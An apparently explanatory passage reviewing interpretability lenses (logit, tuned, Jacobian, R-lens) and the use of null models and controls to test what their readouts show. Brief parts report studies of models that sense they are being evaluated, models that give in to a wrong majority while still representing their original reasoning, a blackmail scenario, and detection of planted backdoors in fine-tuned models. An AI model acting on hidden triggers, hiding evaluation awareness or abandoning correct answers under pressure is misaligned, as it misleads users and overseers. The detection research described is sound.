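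*Overdetermination* means that the model contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model can get from "champagne" to "Paris" through "France", but has also memorised a direct link between the two words. If a researcher removes "France" from the hidden state, the model still answers "Paris" through the direct link, and the researcher may conclude that it never used "France". Someone who removed only the direct link would reach the opposite conclusion. Tightening $k$ does not help, because the duplication is in the network. Removing both routes at once would reveal the duplication.

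A confidence interval resolves neither problem. A researcher could know the score of "Paris" to five decimal places and still not know whether the state stands for one thing or two. Studying fewer cases does not help either. Méloux and colleagues show that dropping questions from a study never shrinks the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and can enlarge it. They recommend reporting every explanation that fits. For the state (1, 1), that would mean writing "France and capital, or Paris" instead of only the top word.

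### Distortions in the map

Underspecification would remain even with a perfect lens. Actual lenses add systematic errors, which a larger sample only measures more precisely.

The logit lens has the simplest of these errors. It reads every layer in the final layer's coordinates, although the meaning of a direction changes between layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer, red. With the Jacobian lens they found "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea", which were as repeatable as the correct words.

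The tuned lens corrects for the drift but tends to skip ahead to the final answer. On the same question, it returned "red" from 38% of the depth onward, with "Mars" ranked lower if it appeared at all. In the first third of the layers, its learned matrix had almost no effect. Removing the learned constant $b$ made its readouts there nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Its advantage at predicting the output in those layers therefore came from a constant that is the same for every prompt. A correct early prediction may reflect the model's usual output more than the prompt.

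*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* attributes the skipping to the difference between a regression and a derivative. A regression captures whatever tends to follow a hidden state, including concepts that only later layers will compute. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to that state, which is too small to trigger the later processing.

This seems to conflict with the Stein-type argument, by which regression and the average derivative give the same slope for normally distributed inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives the gap between the two for other distributions:

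$$W^* - \operatorname{mean}(J) = \operatorname{mean}\big((y - \bar y)\,r^\top\big).$$

Here $W^*$ is the best-fitting slope, $J$ is the derivative at a given hidden state, $y - \bar y$ is the output minus its mean, and $r$ measures how far the distribution of hidden states departs from a normal one at that point. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number and the output is its cube. If the number is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6, and more data would not close this gap. If the number follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, both are 1.

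A second gap would remain even with normal inputs. The theorem treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a transformer it also depends on hidden states at other positions, which are correlated with that one. A regression on one hidden state therefore absorbs part of their influence, which a derivative excludes by holding them fixed.

The derivative has its own weakness, because it is a linear approximation and the later layers are nonlinear. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from this nonlinearity and from non-normal inputs were both larger the further a layer was from the output.

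Averaging over contexts can also hide a real effect. If a direction makes the word "left" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average derivative for "left" is zero. The Jacobian lens then misses the effect, even though the model uses the direction in every context. Adding prompts would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the average closer to zero.

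Pairs of positions also contribute very unequally to the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measures how strongly each position influences itself and each later one, and finds that a small fraction of these pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of the strong pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour, the "short horizon" of the title. Others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. The Jacobian lens is defined over everything the model might say later, but in practice a large part of it concerns what the model is about to say next.

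The researchers then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the cells whose top ten words included a known intermediate concept. The table gives averages over six kinds of task.

| Pairs of positions used | Cells showing the intermediate concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Each position with itself only | 17.1 |
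| All except each position with itself | 15.0 |

Dropping most of the data improved the count, so the weak pairs seem to add noise. A lens built only from each position's effect on itself kept about nine-tenths of the original count. However, the measure does not penalize wrong words, so a lens that put the same concepts into unrelated readouts would score just as well. The study covers one model and is presented as work in progress.

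### Distortions in the vocabulary

Some tokens have an advantage whatever the hidden state contains, because an inner product grows with the length of the token's vector as well as with how closely that vector aligns with the hidden state. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the vector for "capital" to (0, 2) raises its score for the state (1, 1) from 1 to 2 and puts it ahead of "Paris", although its direction has not changed.

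Longer vectors give tokens the greatest advantage at the top of the list, where people look. Suppose the scores of two groups of tokens follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the vectors in one group are 50% longer. The standard deviation of that group's scores is then also 50% larger. If the cutoff for the top of the list is three standard deviations of the shorter-vector group's scores, a token with a longer vector passes it about 17 times as often. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing out the lengths.

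Frequent tokens can have a similar advantage. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector, which newer models often leave out, and this gives every token a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the hidden state. The bonus correlates at about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in text. Null models, the subject of the next section, can measure such advantages for a particular lens.

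Related words also tend to rise in the ranking together. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list that began with "shark", the readout after that one word included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After the model had read a few animals from an 80-word list, nearly all 80 were among the top 25 at some layer, including those it had not yet read. This does not show that the model was thinking about each of these animals, because related words, like neighbouring cells, are not independent pieces of evidence.

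The mathematics of the Jacobian lens explains part of this. A matrix such as the average Jacobian is a sum of *modes*, each of which takes one input direction $v_i$, stretches it by a factor $\sigma_i$ and turns it into an output direction $u_i$. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes the J-lens vector of a token $q$, whose row of the unembedding is $w_q$, as

$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, v_i.$$

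All tokens share the same modes and differ only in how they weight them. Suppose there are two modes, with stretching factors of 10 and 1, and two tokens whose unembedding rows in those modes are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The rows are 106 degrees apart, but the J-lens vectors, (6, 0.8) and (6, −0.8), are only 15 degrees apart, so a hidden state that strongly favours one token will usually favour the other. The more a few modes dominate, the more the tokens' scores rise and fall together. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the J-lens vectors in Claude's early layers lie in a small part of the residual stream.

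The lens has no direction for concepts that need several tokens. For a question about the boundary around a black hole, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* finds "black" at rank 8 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In Claude's blackmail scenario, "black" was the first piece of "blackmail". Somebody who saw only "black" would have to guess the rest from the prompt, so their interpretation would depend on the prompt as much as on the hidden state. Adding up the token vectors does not solve this, since "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum.

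The same paper introduces Concept Lens, which has the model complete promising first tokens into phrases and then scores each phrase against the hidden state. In tests on 2,400 prompts and five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the first tokens came from the Jacobian lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate was at least 80% for every model. Most misses therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates, so a missing phrase does not show that the hidden state lacked the concept.

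### Do early layers lack readable content?

The noisy readouts in the first third of Claude's layers could come from the layers themselves or from the Jacobian lens. The lens's errors grow with distance from the output, which suggests that the lens is the source.

The R-lens, the variant with different rules for passing derivatives back through the model, came out in August 2026 and provides a more direct test. Ordinary derivatives pick up errors at each nonlinear step, which accumulate over dozens of layers. Without changing how the model runs, the R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, replaces the slope of certain nonlinear units with the ratio of their output to their input, and splits credit equally between two signals that are multiplied together.

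On several open models, concepts appeared in the R-lens readout much earlier than in the Jacobian lens readout. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. The advantage generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. The R-lens developers also removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers. In most models, this made the answers worse when the directions came from the R-lens than when they came from the Jacobian lens.

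These results show that the Jacobian lens misses some readable content in early layers. It is less clear whether this is the same kind of content as in the middle layers. Many early R-lens readouts only repeat the current token or give a closely related word, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth". "Italy" at "Verona" may be an association that the model retrieves whenever the name appears, rather than an inference from the text.

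An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a real change occurs in Claude at about 38% of its depth. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In earlier layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend. In later layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The experiment did not use a lens, so a failure of the lens cannot explain the result. Early layers may therefore contain readable associations before the model has settled on an interpretation.

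*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* provides separate support for the R-lens. Concept Lens succeeded in 54.5% of cases with clues from the R-lens, compared with 36.6% with clues from the Jacobian lens. This result does not support the R-lens's early readouts, because the researchers searched only a band of middle layers, where the Jacobian lens already works fairly well.

### English in the middle layers

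When a model answers in a language other than English, its middle-layer readouts often contain English. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readouts included "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, which the researchers took as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests a more mundane explanation. The vectors for a word in two languages probably point in similar directions, and the English one may be longer, perhaps because English tokens are more common. If so, a language-neutral concept of largeness would make "big" outrank its Chinese equivalent every time.

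*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses the logit lens to track the change of language layer by layer. When the model had to produce Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, English function words such as "the" received 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed between 5% and 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33.

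The logit lens uses the same token vectors at every layer, so their lengths alone cannot explain the rise and fall. They could explain it if the hidden state favoured no language around layer 22. English tokens that are more frequent or have longer vectors would then rank highest there and drop again once the state turned towards the target language. The paper's stronger evidence comes from *patching*, in which researchers copy hidden states from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Patching does not rank tokens, and it also indicated that the model starts from a default of English and other well-represented languages in Latin script.

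Claude's behaviour also supports this. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude's Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". Overlap between the English and Chinese directions might explain the change, since moving a hidden state from "big" towards "long" in English may also move it between the equivalent Chinese words. The length of the English vectors does not explain it. The review's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B therefore included the Chinese tokens as a comparison, and the reviewer counted the multilingual result as replicated for both readouts and interventions.

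On balance, the English readouts seem to reflect a real tendency in some models' processing, although they could not have shown this alone. The tendency may differ between models, and the reviewer expects Chinese models to use a mixture of languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to compare three models at the start of their reasoning and found that Qwen-3 turned towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. The paper presents this as suggestive evidence, not causal evidence. It compared English only with everything else because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters for it to tell their tokens apart.

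### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test in 2026 seemed to show that the Jacobian lens does not work on GPT-2. It compared that lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts not used in fitting, measuring how highly each ranked the model's own top next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

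In the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions. They call this a feature because they want to see intermediate steps before the answer displaces them. A lens that showed "Mars" as a step towards the answer "red" would match the model's prediction less well at every layer where it showed that step. GPT-2 also favours the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues had found to work reasonably well on that model.

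The same test also scored tokens one to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse again. On GPT-2 medium, its deficit was larger for most of the later positions than for the first. This result is harder to dismiss than the previous one because the lens is supposed to reflect what a model may say later. It counts against describing the lens as a general forecast of upcoming text, but it does not show whether the lens can find an intermediate concept that the model never writes.

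Follow-up checks showed that token frequency strongly affects the measure. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the reduced lens produced only nine different top-ranked tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. It had won by listing common tokens, which are often the right prediction. Removing the fixed frequency bonus worsened the median rank of the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, although the logit lens still won at every layer.

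A fairer replication would use questions that the model can answer and that have a known intermediate step. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports such tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens recovered the intended word behind a misspelling and the English concepts behind foreign-language prompts. It scored poorly on passages that hint at an unnamed concept, but the reviewer counted that test as a success after looking at individual examples. The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. Those two failures are better evidence against the lens than the GPT-2 result, though the reviewer notes that experimental mistakes or a less capable model could also explain them.

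## Null models: what a lens returns when there is nothing to find

Suppose a researcher finds "spider" in the middle layers for a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The researcher can use a null model to estimate how high "spider" would have ranked if the model had not identified the animal. A null model is a version of the model, lens, prompt or labels built so that the claimed effect is absent. The researcher analyses it in the same way as the original.

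Every null removes something and preserves the rest. Suppose the researcher changes the prompt to ask about the animal that builds dams. This removes the reference to spiders but keeps the form of the question, the topic of animals and any general advantage the lens gives "spider". If "spider" still ranks as high, the preserved features are enough to explain the original readout, and if it ranks far lower, they are not. But the change also removed the word "webs", so a simple association between "webs" and "spider" could still explain the readout.

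The main kinds of null model for a lens differ in which structure they destroy. The last column of the table shows whether researchers have used each one with the Jacobian lens.

| Null | Destroys | Preserves | Question | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | Architecture and prompts | Would an untrained network give this result? | Proposed |
| One layer reinitialised | What one layer learned | All other layers | Does the readout depend on this layer? | Proposed |
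| Shuffled or rotated map | The match between lens and hidden state | Lengths and angles of token vectors (rotation) | Would a mismatched lens do as well? | Run on attention heads, not on readouts |
| Matched prompt | The concept | Most of the wording | Does the word appear without the concept? | Run |
| Control tokens | The link to the concept | Model, lens and prompt | Would a comparable word rank as high? | Run, without exact frequency matching |
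| Shuffled labels | The link between readouts and labels | Both sets of values | Could luck produce this accuracy? | A variant run informally |
| Model before fine-tuning | The effect of fine-tuning | Prompt and architecture | Did fine-tuning cause this? | Run |

### From null runs to a p-value

To compare a result with a null, the researcher first needs a number that summarises the claim, such as the number of layers at which "spider" is in the top ten. Call its value in the real analysis $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then repeats the analysis on $B$ random versions of the null and calculates

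$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null runs with } T \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

This is the *Monte Carlo p-value*. If 3 of 99 null runs equal or beat the real result, it is 4/100, or 0.04.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real run. If the null hypothesis is true, the real run is another draw from the same distribution as the null runs, so it is equally likely to have any rank among all $B+1$ runs. Its chance of being among the top four of 100 is at most 4%. Without the extra 1, a result that beat every null run would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify.

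The formula is valid for any $B$, but the p-value can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 null runs. This limit matters when a researcher tests several layers and uses a stricter threshold to compensate. For the 25 layers that Gurnee and colleagues display, dividing 0.05 by 25 gives a threshold of 0.002. Meeting it requires at least 499 null runs, and with exactly 499 the real result must beat all of them. With 999, one null run may equal or beat the real result.

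More null runs cannot make up for too few prompts. If the null swaps labels within pairs of prompts, as in the coin-toss test of "halfway", eight pairs allow only 256 label assignments. The real assignment is one of them, so the p-value cannot fall much below 1/256, or about 0.004, even with a million shuffles. A p-value below 0.002 requires at least nine pairs.

### Random networks

The most drastic null is a model with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised), Méloux and colleagues randomised BERT's weights and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied at each layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with how positive the review was. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment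 of the reviews better than one would expect from an untrained network.

The correlations arose because the researchers ran many tests and deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, as in the dead-salmon brain scan. They do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

A probe can classify reviews by sentiment even when the network is random. Such a network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains. The probe can learn from labelled examples that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. This accuracy comes from the text and the probe's training. It is real, so correcting for multiple tests would not remove it.

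In the paper's appendix, the researchers used models with random weights, rather than guessing, as the baseline for trained models. They trained a sentiment probe on each layer of the normal BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies with new random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew towards the later layers.

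Less of the effect disappeared in two other tasks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, the middle layers still beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing. The other task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Here the researchers kept the *embeddings*, the vectors with which the model represents its input tokens, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That figure is so large partly because the random copies barely differed from each other, so it shows that the improvement is real but not that it is big.

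The 100 random copies also limit how strict the test can be. The smallest p-value they allow is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Correcting for BERT's twelve layers by dividing 0.05 by 12 would lower the threshold to about 0.0042, so no layer could have passed, however good its probe was.

Comparing a layer with the random copies measures how much the trained layers add to what was already in the input, so a layer that does no better than the copies may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues stress this for parts of speech, which a probe can often decode directly from the embeddings.

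Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge their features by an *auto-interpretability score*. A language model describes a feature after seeing texts that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that autoencoders trained on random transformers could get scores surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. A feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

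The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title emphasizes the metrics, and the revised text makes the narrower claim that several common metrics do not always clearly separate trained from random models. This leaves open whether the features themselves differ in ways the metrics miss.

### Is a random network too easy to beat?

A random network is arguably a weak baseline. It has learned no grammar or facts, so a trained model can outperform it for many reasons unrelated to the claim being tested.

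The sentiment result shows that a random network is not always easy to beat, but that result involves a probe, which is trained on labels and can use whatever traces of the input the network leaves in its hidden states. A Jacobian lens uses no labels. If a researcher randomised the whole model and fitted a new lens to it, each token would get an essentially arbitrary direction, and the readout for the question about webs would be a meaningless list. Models that use the same matrix for input and output might still show the current token. Almost any sensible word would be better than such a readout, so the objection is correct for a single readout, and the test would show only that training matters.

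A random network is more useful when the researcher has many choices about what to measure, as in the search over 22 scores and 11 positions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A random network's readouts are arbitrary but still vary with the words in the prompt, so a search that wide may find a score that happens to separate two sets of prompts. Running the whole search on random networks would show how well the best score tends to separate the prompts when the model has learned nothing.

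Compute is a second problem. Even with ten prompts, fitting a Jacobian lens to a model with 1,600 coordinates takes 16,000 backward passes for each random network, or about eight million for 499 networks.

Less drastic nulls usually take less compute and are stricter tests. One keeps the embeddings and the unembedding but randomises everything in between, to measure how much of a readout comes from the input tokens alone. Another reinitialises a single layer, which then adds noise to the residual stream while everything from the layers below still passes through. If "spider" still appears in later layers, the model does not need the reinitialised layer to produce it. If "spider" disappears, the layer may have been necessary, or the noise may have disrupted everything after it. The researcher can distinguish these cases by checking whether unrelated words, such as those describing the task,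 still appear in the readouts.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest partially trained checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. For the spider example, a demanding null would be a checkpoint that writes fluent English but cannot yet give the animal's number of legs. If "spider" appeared in that checkpoint's readouts, its appearance in the fully trained model's readouts would hardly be evidence that the model used the word to answer the question.

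### Rotating the lens

A researcher can also leave the model alone and randomise the lens. The simplest way is to apply a random rotation $R$ to the hidden state before applying the lens, which gives $A_\ell R h_\ell$ instead of $A_\ell h_\ell$. The rotation changes the state's direction but not its length. The token vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them, so a token with a long vector keeps its advantage, and related words still tend to rise in the ranking together.

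For a single token with vector $v$, the effect is easy to calculate. Over many random rotations, the token's score is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Dividing the real score by this standard deviation gives $\sqrt d$ times the cosine similarity between $v$ and $h_\ell$. In the largest GPT-2, $\sqrt{1600}$ is 40, so a cosine of 0.1 is four standard deviations above zero. A token chosen in advance would reach that by luck about three times in 100,000. But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so on average one or two of them would reach it under any random rotation.

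Randomly rotating the hidden states destroys more than their link to the prompt. The hidden states at one layer may share a large common component. If the vector for "the" points the same way as that component, "the" will rank high for every prompt. A random rotation removes this alignment, so the real rank of "the" will look highly significant even though it has nothing to do with the prompt. Subtracting the average hidden state, rotating only the remainder and adding the average back avoids this problem.

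*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a rotation null on a related problem. It used a rotation to transfer a probe from one model to another, and the transferred probe scored close to the maximum possible. To test whether any rotation would have worked as well, the paper also tried a random one. The score on one of the models, Falcon-Mamba, fell to 0.33, so the particular rotation mattered.

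Gurnee and colleagues also rotated their J-lens vectors, but to test whether some attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, specialise in copying these vectors. The heads they found copied and amplified the real vectors much better than any heads did for the rotated ones. This supports a claim about how the model is wired. Running the same test on readouts would take only matrix multiplications, and Méloux and colleagues recommend rotations partly because they need so little compute.

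### Changing the prompt

Most nulls researchers have run on the Jacobian lens change the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the concept reached the top of a readout. Without that instruction, the concept almost never reached the top, so the lens was not producing it from the copied sentence alone.

But removing the instruction also removes the concept's name, so the word might appear simply because the prompt mentioned it. In further tests, the same researchers found that a bare mention could bring up a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Much of what seems to be deliberate control when compared with no instruction could therefore be priming. Concepts did appear considerably less often when the model was told to ignore them than when it was told to think about them, which is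 evidence of some control because both instructions name the concept.

**The paired-question protocol** varies the question while keeping the text the same. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before a short passage, then read the hidden states within the passage. One question asked the model to predict the next word, which depends on some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. The question came first so that it could affect the hidden states.

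In one example, the next word had to be an adjective. The model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When the model instead had to name the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. "Past" appeared only when the question was about the time of the events. The passage was the same each time, so it cannot explain these differences.

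The wording of a question such as "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" could still bring up grammatical terms in general, including "noun" and "verb". A useful further null would count the wrong labels as well. If "adjective" rises much more than "noun" before an adjective, and the reverse happens before a noun, the readout depends on the passage and not just on the question. The model also used the property under both questions, so the protocol tests only whether the question affects the readout.

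A **minimal pair** is two prompts that differ in only a few words. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) wrote 124 such pairs for Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. One prompt in each pair carried a professional risk, and the other was the same prompt with the risky words replaced. The researchers used a Jacobian lens to measure how far the hidden states favoured words of compliance over words of caution, then subtracted the safe prompt's value from the risky prompt's.

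The difference was statistically significant in two of twelve risk categories after a correction for testing all twelve. There were only about ten pairs per category, so the other ten results may be false negatives. The two significant differences could still be responses to the changed words. A word like "poison" may favour cautionary words even if the model has made no judgement about the request.

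A difference between two prompts may show only that the model has retained information about the changed word. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, although it uses probes instead of lenses. Merin made sets of ten prompts that were identical except for one token and looked at the hidden state at the end of each prompt. In one model, a probe that compared the versions could identify a changed colour word at least 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the word was in an irrelevant sentence. Every token he varied left a similar trace.

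A null for testing whether a model has computed a value such as $a+b$ must still contain $a$ and $b$. Shalev Merin built artificial hidden states that contained both numbers and a random mixture of them, but no specific term for their sum. His test measured whether a state encoded $a+b$ more strongly in addition problems and $a-b$ more strongly in subtraction problems. The largest relative difference in 420 of these simulations was 0.19, so he required at least 0.30 from a real model. None of another 420 simulations passed, and 1 of 270 passed in a later set.

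A lens study could adapt the idea by giving a model "17 + 4" and "17 − 4" as steps in longer calculations. Because both steps contain the same numbers, a record of those numbers would not be enough to explain readouts of "21" for the first and "13" for the second.

### Control words and the Silent Dissent study

A control word lets the researcher compare two words in the same readout, with the model, lens and prompt unchanged. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* scores "fictional" and "simulation" against everyday words, which cancels any shift that affects all the words equally. The 95% confidence interval for the score's AUC was 0.640 to 0.712 on real user conversations, but 0.477 to 0.561 on EvalAwareBench, a range that includes chance.

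Ni and Zou (2026) included a control word in every measurement in *Silent Dissent*, which tested whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the reasoning behind its original answer. Their prompts had an unstated middle step, or *bridge*. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain, the bridge, and then Madrid. The model first answered alone. Scripted "peers" then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

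The researchers checked whether the bridge was among the lens's top 100 words just before the second answer, averaging over layers they had chosen on other facts. They then subtracted the rate for a control bridge, such as another country, which came from a different fact of the same type and appeared nowhere in the conversation. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first model they studied, the control's rate during development was only 0.02 to 0.05.

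Because the controls were drawn at random from the same category, general advantages such as word frequency tend to cancel out. A common country name can be the bridge for one question and the control for another. Individual pairs may still differ in frequency, so bridges and controls are matched only on average.

The control does not rule out association. "Spain" might rank above the control country only because the model associates it with "Sagrada Familia", even if the model is no longer working out the answer. Another condition in the study helps address this. In it, a coordinator told the model to state a particular answer whatever it believed, while the landmark's name and the model's earlier answer remained in the conversation.

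| Model | Answering alone | After giving in to peers | Told what to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Each value is the rate for the original bridge minus the rate for the control. The middle column comes from the main test and the other two from the facts used to develop the method, so small differences between columns mean little. In Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, the bridge almost disappeared when the model was told what to answer, although the landmark's name was still there. It therefore seems that association with the name can't explain the values of 0.22 and 0.24. In Qwen3.5-4B, this association may explain part of the 0.85.

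Ni and Zou also looked for the bridge behind the peers' wrong answer, which would be Italy in the example. For this test they used a different null, in which one peer only mentioned having considered the wrong answer and the model kept its own. In the first three models, the peers' bridge scored 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 after the models gave in, but no more than 0.03 under the null, so exposure to the wrong answer was not enough to produce the higher scores. They do not claim that the models worked out the peers' reasoning, because most of the wrong answers fitted many possible bridges and the readout could reflect association with the answer.

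Null models cannot show whether a method can detect anything, because a lens that never returned the right word would pass every null. Researchers therefore also need a *positive control*, a case where they know the effect is present. Ni and Zou first tried to read the model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions. As a positive control, they told the model to report a letter other than the one it preferred. The lens ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they could not treat the low rate in the real experiment as evidence that the model had changed its mind.

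The zero for Llama in the table needs the same caution, because the lens could find the bridge in this model in some versions of the conversation but not others. When the researchers hid Llama's earlier answer, the score after the model gave in rose from 0.03 to 0.25.

### Shuffled labels

To test a claimed difference between groups of prompts, a researcher can keep the readouts and reassign the labels at random. If a score separates "suspicious" from "unsuspicious" prompts with an AUC of 0.72, shuffling the labels a few hundred times shows how often chance alone would produce an AUC at least that high. Hartman's interactive notebook, *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, demonstrates the principle with data on cars. It repeatedly splits the cars into two random groups and tests every feature for a difference, so any significant result is a false positive.

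Completely shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the topics of the prompts, so this null is too easy to beat when topic could explain the result. A reader's comment under *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a stricter null. The commenter used a Jacobian lens to look for a hidden property in prompts that contained a hint, and built the null from matching prompts without the hint, each given the label of its original.

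The result was 0.746 for real data and 0.591 for the null, whose interval ran from 0.532 to 0.659. If these figures are AUCs, as seems likely, chance is 0.5, which lies below that interval, so the null result was above chance, although the commenter called it chance. A plausible reason is that the matching prompts had the same topics as the originals, and topic partly predicted the label. In that case, 0.591 is roughly what the lens achieves from topic alone, and 0.746 should be compared with 0.591 instead of 0.5.

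The commenter also tried a simple classifier that used only the words of the text. It scored 0.690, and the lens did not beat it by the margin the commenter had set in advance. A text-only baseline like this is worth running in any study that presents a lens as a detector, because it shows what a person could learn without examining the model's internals.

### The model before fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning caused a readout by giving the same prompt to the model from before the fine-tuning. Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude's training as an assistant. Words of empathy or concern for safety appeared only in the trained version's readouts while it was still processing the user's message. This is good evidence that the training made a difference, but it does not show which part mattered. Training on conversations between users and an assistant might be enough by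 itself.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran into this problem when they looked for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have several backdoors and compared each version with the original. They extracted the main directions in which the two models' weights or average hidden states differed and translated those into words, rather than applying a lens to the hidden state for one prompt. Their best method applied the *J++-lens*, a refinement of the Jacobian lens, to differences in the weights, and put a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

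The original model is a weak null here because any fine-tuning changes the weights. For each backdoor, the researchers therefore trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections were false, and comparison with the original model alone would have missed both errors. One was a set of words about refusal in the readouts of a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The other was the trigger itself, which one method ranked near the top. It ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to recognize the trigger but had no backdoor.

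### What a good null preserves

These cases suggest that a null model should keep every ordinary reason for a word to appear and remove only the reason being tested. For a lens, the most important ones to keep are word frequency, topic and the similarity between layers.

Suppose a lens ranks "test" in its top 100 for 5% of hidden states in ordinary text, and "marmot" for 0.01%. In 1,000 readouts from an agent's work, "test" would appear about 50 times and "marmot" probably not at all, even if the work had no effect on either word. "Marmot" is therefore a useless control for "test". A word that is equally frequent in text would be a better control. A word that the lens returns equally often for ordinary text would be better still, because this also accounts for vector length and for any component that all hidden states share.

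Shuffling can also preserve word frequency. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next. Because common words often repeat by chance, they compared the real readouts with the same readouts in shuffled order. The real readouts were hardly more persistent than the shuffled ones in the early layers but clearly more persistent in the middle layers.

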